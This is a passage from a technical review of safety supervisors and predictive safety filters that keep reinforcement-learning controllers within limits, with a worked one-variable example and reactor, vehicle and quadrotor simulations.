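- The supervisor follows the algorithm of Bo and colleagues and uses the mixed-integer program as its check.
- maxItr is infinite, so the supervisor may retrain the policy without limit at a single state.

The conclusion is that xₖ lies in R for every k ≥ 0. Theorem 1 has the same conclusion for a system without disturbances, where the supervisor checks only one possible next state.

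The proof is an induction over the sampling instants. The initial state is in R by assumption, so it remains to show that the system always moves from a state in R to another state in R. This step combines three claims:

1. An action with J* ≤ 0 keeps the next state in R.
2. Every state in R has such an action.
3. The supervisor finds one.

An action with J* ≤ 0 is safe by the definition of the margin. The disturbance that actually occurs is in W, so it can push the next state past a face by at most J*, which is zero or negative. The next state therefore satisfies every inequality Aᵢx⁺ ≤ bᵢ. This holds wherever the action came from, and even if R is not invariant. Bo and colleagues cite the definition of an invariant set here, but that definition only ensures that some safe action exists. Passing the check shows that the proposed action is safe.

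For a safe action to exist, the set must be invariant in the strict sense, meaning that a single action works against every w in W. The interval from −0.1 to 0.1 meets only the looser reading of Bo and colleagues' definition, and there even the best action has J* = 0.1.

The proof does not depend on the offline training. A better-trained policy triggers fewer rejections, but the induction works equally well for an untrained one. The proof also relies on the claim that the supervisor finds a safe action, and it has a gap at that step.

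### Searching without a time limit

Bo and colleagues argue that a policy with a non-zero exploration rate, given unlimited attempts at the same state, "exhaustively explores all possible actions" and so discovers a safe one. This is correct if the policy chooses from a finite list. Suppose the list for the one-variable system has 21 actions, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the policy picks one at random in 10% of its attempts. Each attempt has at least a 1 in 210 chance of trying −1. The chance of never trying −1 falls below 1% after 1,000 attempts and approaches zero as attempts continue.

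With a finite list of actions, the engineer has to compute the safe set for those actions. If the strongest action available were −0.9 instead of −1, the state could move from 4 to 4.1 even with the best choice, and the largest safe interval would shrink to [−3.5, 3.5].

The argument fails when an action, such as a coolant temperature or a braking force, can take infinitely many values. At x = 4, the only safe action is −1, and a policy that samples from a continuous distribution has probability zero of drawing exactly −1. The probability is still zero over infinitely many attempts, because the probabilities for each attempt add up to zero. With maxItr infinite, the supervisor would keep retraining and never apply an action.

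Software often clips actions to the permitted range, which turns every draw below −1 into −1 and so gives −1 a positive, though possibly tiny, probability. If the policy's proposals scatter around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, only one in 3.5 million falls below −1. At 0.20 seconds per check, the average measured for the reactor, the search would take about eight days unless retraining moved the proposals toward −1. Clipping helps only if the safe action is at a limit of the permitted range. In the smaller safe set from −0.2 to 0.2, the only safe action at x = 0.1 is −0.12, which clipping never produces.

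Below 4, the average number of random draws needed to find a safe action is finite, but it grows without bound as the state approaches the edge, so no fixed maxItr is enough for every state.

Retraining can also make the policy less random. Suppose the chance of a safe proposal is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/16 on the second, 1/64 on the third and so on. The exploration rate never reaches zero, but these chances add up to only 1/3, so the search fails forever with a probability of at least 2/3. The search succeeds with probability 1 if the chance of a safe proposal at a given state never drops below some fixed positive number, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The theorem does not include this condition.

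Even where an unlimited search must succeed, it may not finish before the next action is due, so a real supervisor needs the backup table. Neither theorem covers the table, because both assume that maxItr is infinite, in which case the algorithm never reaches it. The theorems therefore apply only to a supervisor that cannot be run in real time, and they prove nothing about the backup actions that a supervisor with a deadline depends on.

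### A theorem that includes the backup policy

A small change closes the gap. Let R = {x : Ax ≤ b} be a set that contains x₀. Let κ be a backup policy that assigns to every state x in R an available action κ(x) such that

f(x, κ(x), w) is in R for every w in W.

At each sampling instant, the supervisor applies the proposed action if it is available and the supervisor has established J* ≤ 0 before the deadline. Otherwise it applies κ(x). Under this rule, xₖ is in R for every k ≥ 0 if the system follows the model and w stays in W.

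The proof is again by induction. Suppose that xₖ is in R. If the supervisor applies the proposed action, then J* ≤ 0, so the next state is in R for every w in W. Otherwise, it applies κ(xₖ), and the next state is in R by the condition on κ. In both cases xₖ₊₁ is in R, and the claim follows because x₀ is in R.

This version makes no assumption about training, exploration or the number of updates. The supervisor may still retrain the policy after a rejection, with any maxItr that leaves time for the backup action. The theorem also holds if the check wrongly rejects some actions, as long as it never wrongly accepts one. If the solver runs out of time or a bound is too conservative, the supervisor only uses κ more often. The theorem no longer needs to assume that R is invariant, because this follows from having a backup policy that meets the condition.

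The engineer now has to verify κ at the design stage. For the one-variable system, κ(x) = −0.25x works on [−4, 4] because its size is at most 1 and it gives x⁺ = 0.95x + w, whose size is at most 3.8 + 0.2 = 4. The supervisor should look up κ(x) before it starts the check, so that the action is ready if the deadline arrives before the check finishes.

Fang and colleagues include the backup policy in their safety theorem in a similar way. Their generalized governor allows the state to leave the set for a while, so they cannot use induction on "the state is in the set". Instead, they take an arbitrary later time and go back to the last time the governor found an acceptable action, which exists because the first search succeeded. That action led to a state that forms a pair in the set with some target. The nominal policy has been in control with a fixed target since that state, and by the definition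 of the set it respects all limits from then on.

### Safe for ever and no nearer to the target

With or without a backup policy, these theorems establish only invariance. Suppose the target of the one-variable system is x = 0 and the policy applies u = 3.5 − 1.2x, which gives x⁺ = 3.5 + w at every step. Every check returns J* = −0.3 and the supervisor never intervenes, but the state stays between 3.3 and 3.7 and never approaches zero.

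Bo and colleagues rely on the reward to bring the system to its target, for example by penalizing distance from a set point. This encourages convergence but does not guarantee it.

The supervisor's corrections can keep the state from settling. Suppose a badly trained policy always proposes +1 and the backup table contains −1 for every positive state. The supervisor accepts +1 whenever x is at most 2.33 and otherwise applies −1. Without disturbances, a state that starts between 1.8 and 3.8 keeps moving up and down within that range forever.

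Corrections can also stop a system that would have reached its target on its own. If a robot's policy steers straight at a target behind a round obstacle, the nearest safe action may cancel the forward motion, and the robot comes to rest in front of the obstacle. Researchers have analysed this effect for filters based on a control barrier function, a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Such a filter applies the nearest action that keeps b(x) from falling too fast. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that the standard filter can create unwanted resting points only on the boundary of the safe set. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) shows that, for linear systems with several constraints, every resting point is either at the target or on the boundary.

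These results narrow down where a system can get stuck, but they do not show that this is rare. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many trajectories ended at unwanted resting points, some on the edges of elliptical obstacles. After the policy and the filter were trained together under an additional condition for convergence, trajectories from the same initial states reached the target.

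### Requiring progress at every step

The condition uses a Lyapunov function V(x), a measure of distance from the target that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces V by an amount that depends on the current distance, the state must approach the target. With disturbances, V cannot keep falling to zero, because the next disturbance may push the state away again. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual goal in this case, input-to-state stability, which means that the distance from the target never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that fades with time and one that depends on the size of the disturbances.

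For the one-variable system, V(x) = |x| is enough. On the interval [−3, 3], the supervisor can accept an action only if, for every w in W,

|x⁺| ≤ max(0.94|x|, 0.2).

Some action always meets this condition. The policy u = −1.2x, limited to the range from −1 to 1, keeps the size of the next state at or below the larger of 1.2|x| − 0.8 and 0.2. For |x| up to 3.07, 1.2|x| − 0.8 is at most 0.94|x|. This policy can therefore serve as the backup.

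Repeating the condition k times gives

|xₖ| ≤ max(0.94ᵏ|x₀|, 0.2).

A state that starts at a distance of 3 comes within 0.2 in at most 44 steps, since 3 × 0.94⁴⁴ is just under 0.2. It then stays there because the condition never permits a larger value. This holds for any learned policy, however badly trained. The backup policy alone would need at most 8 steps, so the condition leaves the learned policy some freedom.

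The result is slightly weaker than input-to-state stability, where the second term shrinks if the disturbances are smaller than expected. Here the limit of 0.2 comes from the bound on w, whatever disturbances actually occur.

The example also shows what the requirement costs. At x = 2.5, the different conditions allow these actions:

| Requirement for every w in W | Actions allowed at x = 2.5 | Steps needed at most from 3 to within 0.2 |
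|---|---|---|
| Next state in [−4, 4] | −1 to 0.8 | no limit |
| Next state in [−3, 3] | −1 to −0.2 | no limit |
| Distance falls by 1% per step, down to 0.2 | −1 to −0.725 | 270 |
| Distance falls by 6% per step, down to 0.2 | −1 to −0.85 | 44 |

The 6% requirement leaves a range only 0.15 wide, compared with 1.8 for the safety check on the full set. The supervisor will therefore reject many safe actions. Relaxing the requirement to 1% nearly doubles the range but makes the guaranteed convergence about six times as slow.

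With a limit of 0.2, u = −1.2x is the only action that passes once the state is within 0.2 of the target, because the disturbance alone can move the state by 0.2. A limit of 0.3 is more practical. It allows actions from −0.22 to −0.02 at x = 0.1. With this limit, the state comes within 0.3 of the target in at most 38 steps.

No controller can guarantee that the distance shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step from every state in the safe set. In the worst case, the strongest push reduces the distance by only 0.5% at x = 3.9 and does not reduce it at x = 4. A supervisor could apply the strongest push until the distance is at most 3, then switch to the condition above. This takes at most 26 steps from 3.99, but from exactly 4 the worst disturbances can keep the state there forever. The largest safe set can therefore include states from which no controller can guarantee convergence.

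The supervisor can check this condition with the same kind of program. At a given x, the right-hand side is a number, so the supervisor checks whether the next state lies in a smaller interval around zero. In higher dimensions, if the target is at the origin and every bᵢ is positive, the engineer can take V(x) to be the largest of the ratios Aᵢx/bᵢ. The states with V(x) ≤ s then form the polytope Ax ≤ s·b, a scaled copy of the safe set, and the supervisor can run its usual check with s·b in place of b. But the engineer first has to show that for every state, some action reduces this V by the required percentage, which invariance alone does not guarantee.

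If the goal is to keep the state anywhere in a target zone, as in some of the chemical processes for which Bo and colleagues designed their method, V can measure the distance from the zone. The zone, or a slightly larger region around it, must itself be a safe set, because otherwise the state could reach it and be unable to stay.

### Predictive stability filters

For many systems, a simple distance to the target has to grow before it can shrink. A car that is left of its lane and pointing left will drift further away before steering brings it back. A supervisor that required the sideways distance to shrink at every step would find no acceptable action in that state.

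*Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances* (Didier, Zanelli and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring the cost of a whole plan instead of the distance at one moment. Its method builds on the predictive safety filter, which plans a sequence of N actions at every sampling instant. The predicted states must stay within the limits, with some room for disturbances, and the last one must lie in a small terminal set where a simple controller can take over. Among these plans, the filter looks for one whose first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's proposal, applies that action, and plans again at the next instant.

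The cost of a plan is the sum of a stage cost l for each step and a terminal cost for the last state. The stage cost grows with the distance from the target and the size of the action. In the car example, the cost can fall from the first step because a good plan already includes the later return to the lane.

The filter compares each new plan with the old one. After every step, it drops the action it has just applied, corrects the remaining actions for the disturbance that occurred and adds an action of the terminal controller at the end. The updated old plan has a cost, V_old, and its first step has a stage cost, l_old. The filter accepts a new plan only if the plan's predicted cost at the next instant is at most

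V_old − (1 − ρ) l_old,

where the engineer chooses ρ between 0 and 1. If the old plan costs 10 and its first step costs 2, the new cost may be at most 8 for ρ = 0 and at most 9.98 for ρ = 0.99. A very large ρ switches the requirement off and leaves an ordinary safety filter.

Didier and colleagues prove convergence under these main conditions:

- The model and the costs are continuous, and the stage cost is zero only at the target.
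- After any disturbance in W, the corrected old plan still respects the limits and ends in the terminal set.
- Without a disturbance, following the old plan lowers its cost.
- Inside the terminal set, the terminal controller provides a valid plan that costs no more than the terminal cost.

For any ρ with 0 ≤ ρ < 1, the filter then always has a solution and the state converges to a region around the target, whatever the learned controller proposes. The state converges because the requirement lowers the cost at each step, while a disturbance can raise it by only a limited amount. For example, if each step removed 10% of the cost and a disturbance could add up to 0.5, the cost would fall towards 5, where the two effects balance.

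The proof shows that such a region exists and that it shrinks as the disturbances get smaller. It does not give the region's size, which the engineer has to work out for each system. For the one-variable system, however, the condition itself includes the limit of 0.2.

The guarantee holds for any plan that meets the constraints, so the solver may stop before it finds the best one. The filter also needs the disturbance w from the last step. If w is added to the next state, it is the difference between the measured and the predicted state. Otherwise the filter needs a way to reconstruct it.

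### Two strengths of convergence

In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) distinguish two guarantees that a filter of this kind can give. Under the weaker one, bounded convergence, a state that starts close to the target stays close and converges to it, but may pass through the target early on and leave it again. The stronger one, uniform asymptotic stability, applies the same requirement from every later moment, so a state that has reached the target must stay there.

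The filter of Milios and colleagues enforces either guarantee through an upper limit on the cost of the plan. For bounded convergence, only the initial limit has to depend on the distance from the target. Afterwards, the limit falls by at least a fraction ζ of each stage cost. If the state reaches the target while the limit is still 5, the learned controller can move the state away again within that limit. For uniform asymptotic stability, the limit must depend on the current distance at every step, so it is zero at the target and prevents such an excursion.

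The weaker guarantee suits experiments that collect training data, since the learned controller can explore widely before the system settles for the next run. The guarantee also bounds the total stage cost. If the first plan has a cost of 10 and ζ is never below 0.1, the stage costs of the whole run add up to at most 100. The stage costs must therefore approach zero, and so must the distance from the target.

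Both theorems require a continuous stage cost that grows with the distance and, at each step, a follow-up plan whose cost meets the new limit. Plans must also exist for all states near the target. Unlike the result of Didier and colleagues, the theorems assume no disturbances. Milios and colleagues outline how to handle disturbances by keeping the real state within a tube around the predicted one, but do not carry out the proof.

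### The cost in interventions

A filter that enforces convergence must correct some actions that a safety filter would allow. Didier and colleagues simulated a miniature car that had lost stability on a slippery surface, with a controller that could not recover by itself. The ordinary safety filter kept the car within its lateral limits. With ρ = 0 or ρ = 0.99, the filter also enforced convergence. At the looser setting, it intervened less often, but the car took longer to settle. When random disturbances acted at every step, the filter kept intervening even close to the target, much as the limit of 0.2 leaves little freedom near zero in the one-variable system.

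Milios and colleagues let the filter choose ζ at every step, with a minimum of 0.1. In their simulation of a human driver making two lane changes, the filter passed the driver's inputs unchanged for the first five seconds, including some very harsh steering. After that, the driver's inputs would have destabilised the car, so the filter intervened, keeping ζ at its minimum to change the inputs as little as the guarantee allowed.

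Some useful manoeuvres are impossible under any fixed rate of decrease. In *Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Saccani, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a pendulum that must reach the upright position while an obstacle sweeps across its path. To avoid the obstacle, the pendulum must take a detour that temporarily raises the plan's cost. With ρ fixed at 0.5, the cost has to fall at every step, and the planned path would have hit the obstacle. They therefore let ρ rise as high as 10 while the learned controller's input is large and return it to 0.5 as the input fades. The pendulum then made the detour and settled upright.

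The stronger evidence against a fixed rate is the proof that the adjustable rate permits every trajectory that the fixed rate does, and some others whenever the fixed limit restricts the choice of action. The simulation alone is not strong evidence, because its fixed-rate filter received no input from a learned controller.

The extra freedom requires the learned controller's input to fade quickly enough for the sum of the squared inputs to be finite, because a controller that kept proposing large inputs could postpone convergence for ever. Saccani and colleagues build the policy so that this holds for any values of its trained parameters. In their proof, the old plan, shifted by one step, always satisfies the constraints of the new problem, so the filter has a safe action at every step, just as the supervisor always has one from its verified backup policy. But the proof assumes that there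 are no disturbances, so the shifted plan still fits the state exactly.

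## What simulations have shown

### The reactor without disturbances

In 2023, Bo and colleagues tested their supervisor on a simulation of the stirred-tank reactor. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each of the 20 training runs had 10,000 episodes, and each episode had 200 steps covering 20 minutes of reactor time. A step earned 10,000 points if the next state was in the safe set and lost 1,000 points if it was not.

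As the theorem requires, every episode started in the safe set, and the program reset the state whenever it left the set. For comparison, Bo and colleagues trained other policies with the operating limits in place of the safe set. They then tested all policies without a supervisor from the same 10,000 initial states and counted an episode as a failure if the state left the safe set.

| Training episodes | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
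|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, trained with the safe set | 8.42% | 8.30% | 6.55% | 5.52% | 4.84% |
| Failures, trained with the limits only | 34.30% | 25.84% | 19.83% | 16.56% | 14.58% |

After 50,000 episodes, the policies trained with the limits failed more often than the others did after 10,000. One likely reason is that many of their episodes started in states from which crossing a limit was unavoidable. Another is that the penalty came late, since the system may take several steps to cross a limit from such a state. The experiment changed the starting states, the reward and the resets together, so it does not show which change helped most. Even with the better method, the failure rate was almost 5%.

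Bo and colleagues added the supervisor to a policy with a near-average failure rate of 7.91%, and the state stayed in the safe set in all 10,000 episodes. Without disturbances, a nominal check was enough.

The supervisor also retrained the policy after rejections. When Bo and colleagues removed the supervisor and repeated the original test, the retrained policy failed in 0.02% of episodes, with 2 failures instead of 791. Five times as much offline training had only reduced the average failure rate from 8.42% to 4.84%. Retraining during operation was probably more effective because it concentrated on states where the policy was about to fail. But this result comes from a single policy, and one of the other 19 reached 0.02% through offline training alone. Bo and colleagues do not state whether the retraining episodes started from the same states as the test. If they did, the policy may fail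 more often from other states.

In the two plotted episodes, the reactor settled at the same steady state from different starting points, although the reward did not require this. The reactor can therefore converge even when convergence is not guaranteed.

### What the worst-case check adds

In a second experiment, the simulation drew new disturbances in the incoming stream uniformly from W at every step, and the safe set was the smaller, robust one. The supervisor again kept the state in the safe set for all 10,000 episodes when it checked actions with the mixed-integer program. With a nominal check, the state left the set in 28 episodes (0.28%).

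Both tests started with the same trained policy, so the difference comes from the check and from what the policy learned when the check rejected its actions. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the two checks had the same failure rate, the probability of all 28 failures occurring with the nominal check would be about 1 in 270 million.

The rate of 0.28% is low because a failure occurs only when the policy proposes an action that takes the predicted state close to the edge and the disturbance then pushes the state across. In the one-variable system, a nominal check accepts a predicted state of 3.9, and a uniformly drawn disturbance pushes it past 4 in a quarter of cases. An opponent who chose the disturbance would push it past 4 every time. A policy that operates closer to the edge, for example because production is more profitable there, would also fail more often under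 a nominal check. The 0.28% rate is therefore specific to this policy and these disturbances, and is weak evidence about nominal checks in general.

### How much zero failures can prove

Zero failures in 10,000 episodes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.03%, by the 95% bound used earlier for unsupervised policies. At that rate, a reactor running all year, or for about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes, would leave the safe set about eight times. The bound applies only to random initial states and uniform disturbances.

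Uniform draws rarely produce the cases the safe set is meant to withstand. The chance that both disturbances fall in the worst tenth of their ranges at the same step is 1 in 100. The chance that this happens five steps in a row is 1 in 10 billion, and the test had only 2 million steps. In a real plant, an upstream heater that runs too hot can keep the inlet warm for many minutes. The simulation almost certainly never produced such a sequence, although the proof covers it.

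Bo and colleagues have not shown that the reactor's polytope is invariant. If it is not, tests with random disturbances can miss the problem. Suppose the one-variable supervisor used the interval [−4.16, 4.16], which is slightly too large. From 4.15, the strongest push takes the state to 3.98 on average, back inside the true safe set. The state leaves the interval only if the disturbance w exceeds 0.18, which happens in 5% of uniform draws. A test would therefore have to reach the narrow strip near the edge many times before the defect showed. A more demanding test would start from the corners of the polytope and apply the worst disturbance at every step.

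The simulated reactor followed the same equations as the supervisor's model, so the simulations could reveal programming errors or a badly wrong safe set, but not the effects of an inaccurate model. Bo and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor used the backup table, so it is unclear how thoroughly the simulations tested it.

### Economic objectives

The policy in the tests above was rewarded only for staying in the safe set. Bo and colleagues also trained a second policy to keep the concentration of unreacted material low, as a measure of economic performance. A third policy had the same aim but was also penalized when the temperature left the range of 348 to 352 kelvin. With the supervisor, none of the three policies left the safe set in 500 episodes.

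The economic policy scored 2.2% higher than the original one, and the policy with the temperature zone scored 3.4% higher. These gains correspond to a fall in average concentration from about 0.518 moles per litre to 0.507 and 0.502 respectively. The purely economic policy was evidently not optimal, because the policy with the temperature zone did better even though an additional aim cannot raise the best attainable economic score.

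The best steady state for the undisturbed reactor would score nearly a fifth higher than either policy, but its temperature is 354.98 kelvin, only 0.02 kelvin below the limit. If the inlet were 2 kelvin too warm, the reactor's temperature would rise by at least 0.2 kelvin in one step, so the supervisor would reject the coolant temperature that holds the reactor at this steady state. Bo and colleagues think the policies stay away from the edge of the set because the reward balances profit against the risk of leaving it.

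Caution probably explains only part of the gap. A steady state at 352 kelvin, still inside the zone and 3 kelvin below the limit, would score about 7% more than the better policy, according to the reactor's equations. Imperfect training is a likely cause of the rest. Bo and colleagues did not compare the same policy's score with and without the supervisor, so the supervisor's effect on the score is unknown.

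### Cruise control and soft landing

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested their action governor on adaptive cruise control. The simulated car had to keep its headway time, the gap to the car in front divided by its own speed, between 1 and 2 seconds. Below 5 metres per second, it had to keep the gap itself between 5 and 10 metres. The car in front followed 30-second segments of FTP-75, a standard driving cycle for city traffic.

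With the governor, the car never broke these limits in 20 training experiments. Without it, the car broke them often at first, mainly because training started from a policy that aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, outside the permitted range. Even the fully trained policy occasionally came too close or fell too far behind when it drove without the governor, which is stronger evidence that the governor is useful. The governor also sped up learning, since the headway stayed between 1 and 2 seconds and the rewards varied less.

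This test used more realistic disturbances than the reactor study, because a car in traffic may brake or accelerate for several seconds at a time. But Li and colleagues derived their disturbance bound of 1.5 metres per second squared from the driving cycle used in the test, so the car in front never braked harder than the governor was designed to handle.

In their 2022 study, Li and colleagues simulated a magnet pulling a tray of tools towards a workstation 5 metres away. The tray must slow to at most 0.5 metres per second by the time it arrives, and the governor is given only a range for its mass, 0.5 to 1.5 kilograms. To provoke violations, they added a force of up to 1 newton that always pushed the tray in its direction of motion. The learned policy broke the limits on its own but not with the governor. The added force followed a simple rule, however, and a different sequence of forces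 might be more harmful.

In 500 simulations with random masses and forces, no violations occurred, which bounds the failure rate at 0.6% for those conditions. In another test, the policy had to adapt to a new mass and a workstation half a metre further away. It did so without a violation in 20 experiments, whereas conventional training produced violations that became rarer but did not disappear.

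In the 2026 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues tested the generalized governor on a system that differed from its model. The model was linear with two state variables, but the simulated system also contained the term sin(10x₁), which changes rapidly with the first state variable, x₁. The governor treated this term as an unknown disturbance between −1 and 1. It kept the state within its limits while a learning algorithm estimated the term from data and improved the controller.

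This simulation shows that a supervisor can tolerate a modelling error that fits inside W, as this one did by construction. A filter based on a control barrier function also respected the limits from the same starting point, so the simulation does not show that the governor is safer than other filters. Fang and colleagues argue for the governor by pointing to the proof that a safe action exists at every step.

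### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Some later methods use an explicit safe set differently. A supervisor may let the state run right up to the edge of the set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses this with a filter for linear systems that limits how much of the remaining room the next state may use up. In the interval [−4, 4], a state of 2 has used half the room. If the next state may use up at most half of what remains, it has to lie between −3 and 3. The proof relies on smaller copies of the safe set also being invariant. With disturbances, some copies are no longer invariant, such as the interval [−0.1, 0.1] discussed earlier.

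*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) removes the need to check actions during operation. The policy chooses from a finite list of feedback rules, each of which keeps the state in a given safe set. In a quadcopter hovering task, the list ensured safety, and learning improved only performance.

The drawback is a narrower choice of actions. In the one-variable system, the rules u = −0.27x, −0.3x and −0.33x all keep the state in [−3, 3], and the policy can switch among them at any time. At x = 2, the policy can choose only −0.54, −0.6 or −0.66, although every action from −1 to 0.4 is safe.

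Training can also start from a good conventional controller, with no supervisor. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, built a neural network that initially reproduces an optimal controller for a linear approximation of the system. They trained it on a simulated reactor based on a real industrial incident, in which temperatures above 480 kelvin can start a runaway reaction. The temperature never passed this limit in 50 training episodes. With DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that starts from a random network, it passed the limit once in one run and nine times in another.

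Zero violations in 50 episodes is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, so the result hardly differs from that of the better DDPG run. Braniff and Tian do not claim a safety guarantee for the nonlinear reactor, but their method could complement a supervisor, which would have fewer actions to reject if the policy performed well from the start.

Other recent supervisors learn an approximate boundary between safe and unsafe states. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), such a filter greatly reduced violations while a simulated car was learning, but it gave no formal guarantee. *FAITH* (2026) reports safety rates of 99.98% and 100% in two environments for PPO policies trained with a fixed learned filter. When the policy was trained without the filter's corrections, performance fell because the policy did not adapt to them. Safety also fell slightly,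 probably because the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which made the filter's training data poorer.

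## Systems too large for an explicit safe set

The reactor has only two state variables, so a computer can divide its states into cells. For a quadrotor model with ten state variables, 128 divisions per axis would give more than a billion trillion cells, too many to store.

Linear systems don't need cells, but their polytopes can gain faces in every round of pruning. To find the states that have a suitable action, the computer writes inequalities for the state and the action together. It then eliminates the action by combining every inequality that limits it from above with every inequality that limits it from below. Twenty of each kind produce 400 inequalities in the state alone. Many are redundant, but the computer has to identify and remove them before the rest enter the next round.

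He, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and safe learning-based control of piecewise affine systems* that a large safe set for such a system is usually a union of many polytopes and ellipsoids. A filter for such a union has to solve a mixed-integer program at every step, as the action governor does.

The supervisor can still check single actions in such systems, because it only has to determine whether the system can continue safely from the next state.

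### A plan that ends in a small safe set

Didier and colleagues extended the predictive safety filter with a condition for convergence. The filter needs only a small safe set, such as one around a steady state. It accepts an action if some plan can then bring the system into this set without violating the limits, whatever disturbances in W occur. The states from which such a plan exists form a larger safe set that nobody has to compute.

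Planning for every sequence of disturbances separately would take too long. Even in the one-variable system, a plan of 20 steps faces about a million sequences in which w is always at one end of its range. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, avoid this for linear systems x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. They plan for an undisturbed copy of the system, with states z and actions v, and let a feedback rule deal with the disturbances:

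u = v + K(x − z)

The deviation e = x − z then follows e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. If the engineer chooses K so that deviations shrink when w = 0, there is a bounded set Ω that the deviation never leaves once inside. The real state therefore stays in a tube of shape Ω around the planned states.

The plan must satisfy tighter limits than the real system. Planned states must stay far enough from the state limits to allow for every deviation in Ω, and planned actions must leave enough of the action range for the feedback. In the one-variable system, K = −1.2 cancels the old deviation, so the new deviation equals w and Ω is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2. The feedback uses up to 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 of the available action. The plan must therefore satisfy |z| ≤ 4.8 and |v| ≤ 0.76.

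At every step, the filter looks for the action closest to the learned controller's proposal, subject to these conditions:

- The plan starts at a state z₀ whose deviation from x lies in Ω.
- It follows the undisturbed model and respects the tightened limits for N steps.
- Its last state lies in the small safe set, far enough inside for any deviation in Ω.
- The applied action is v₀ + K(x − z₀).

This is a convex program, and its size grows only linearly with the length of the plan and the number of state and action variables. With ten state variables, four action variables and 20 steps, it has 294 unknowns.

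A longer plan lets the filter cover more of the largest safe set. Suppose the small set in the example is [−1, 1], so the plan has to end between −0.8 and 0.8. With N steps, the filter finds a plan from every state up to 4 − 3/1.2ᴺ. That is 2.79 for N = 5, 3.52 for N = 10 and 3.92 for N = 20, or 70%, 88% and 98% of the largest safe set [−4, 4]. A shorter plan also rules out more actions. At x = 3, where the explicit check allows actions up to 0.2, the filter allows actions up to 0.11 with 20 steps but only up to −0.38 with ten.

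### Why the previous plan is still usable

The filter is useful only if, after accepting an action, it can always find a plan at the next step. The previous plan ensures that it can. For N = 3 and x = 2 in the example, one valid plan uses the actions −0.7, −0.76 and −0.76, which take the state to 1.7, 1.28 and 0.776. The filter applies −0.7, and the worst disturbance takes the real state to 1.9 instead of 1.7.

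The filter can now keep the rest of the plan, starting from 1.7, and add the action −0.155, which holds the planned state at 0.776. Because the real state is 0.2 above the plan, the feedback adds −0.24 to the planned −0.76, which is exactly the margin the tightened limits reserved for it. The total is −1, the strongest push available, and it brings the next state to within 0.2 of 1.28.

The same argument works for any linear system. The deviation stays in Ω, so the real state stays in the tube around the old plan. The remaining planned states and actions still respect the tightened limits, which do not change over time. The old plan ends in the small safe set, where a known controller supplies the missing last action. So if a plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step.

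For the last action, it must be possible to keep the planned state in the small set. Wabersich and Zeilinger also cover a weaker case, in which a known controller keeps the system within its limits from the small set but may let it leave that set. The filter may then find no new plan. If so, it follows the old plan to its end, with the feedback active, and then uses the known controller until it finds a plan again. The old plan can also serve as the backup if the solver misses a deadline.

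Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper. The filter changed the proposed actions only near the edge of the safe set, whereas the unfiltered actions soon broke the limits. They estimated Ω from 600 measurements and put the probability that it is valid at 0.97, so this example has a weaker guarantee than the theorem. They also enlarged the small set during operation by adding planned states from earlier solutions and all states between them. After 115 steps, the set covered what they call a "significant portion" of the state space. They don't report a percentage or a solution time.

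### Plans from a learned policy

For a nonlinear model, the search for a plan is no longer convex. In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore use a neural network to generate the plan. They train this network to steer the system into a known safe set, and a second network to choose disturbances that prevent this. During operation, the first network extends the proposed action into a full plan. A convex program then computes a feedback rule and the worst limit violation that any disturbance could cause around the plan. If no disturbance could cause a violation, the filter applies the action. Otherwise it returns to the last verified plan, as in the linear case.

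The convex program checks every plan, so a badly trained network can only make this filter reject more actions, not make it unsafe. The guarantee holds only if the first plan passes the check.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a learned backup policy without optimising a plan. At every step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. The simulated path must stay within the limits and reach a small certified set within a fixed time. The filter then solves a small quadratic program to find the action closest to the proposed one among those that do not reduce the path's safety margins too quickly. The engineer has to certify only the small set and its controller, because the filter checks by simulation at every step whether the learned backup policy succeeds.

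The backup policy determines how large the safe set is. Suppose the one-variable system has no disturbance, so that the largest safe set is [−5, 5], and the backup policy has ten steps to reach [−1, 1]. The rule u = −0.3x succeeds from states up to 2.87, while pushing at full strength succeeds from states up to 4.35. Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy to reach the small set as quickly as it safely can.

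For a unicycle model with three state variables, the learned backup policy enlarged the recoverable set by about 40% compared with a hand-designed one. With a longer simulation time, on one cross-section at a speed of 5 metres per second, the set covered 98.18% of the largest safe set, which Yun and colleagues computed numerically. For a quadrotor with ten state variables, computing the largest set is impractical, so they measured the share of task-relevant states that the backup policy could recover. This share rose from 60% with the hand-designed policy to 84% with the learned one.

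The filtered quadrotor never passed its height limit in 10,000 test episodes, even though the path it was meant to follow went above it. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics card. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but the time per decision only to 0.82 milliseconds. Doubling the number of state variables multiplies the computation in the most demanding part of the simulation by about eight, whereas it squares the number of cells in a grid.

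These results assume an exact model and no disturbances. The filter enforces its conditions only at selected moments along the simulated path, so the proof also requires a sufficiently high control rate and a model that does not change too abruptly.

### A neural network as the safe set

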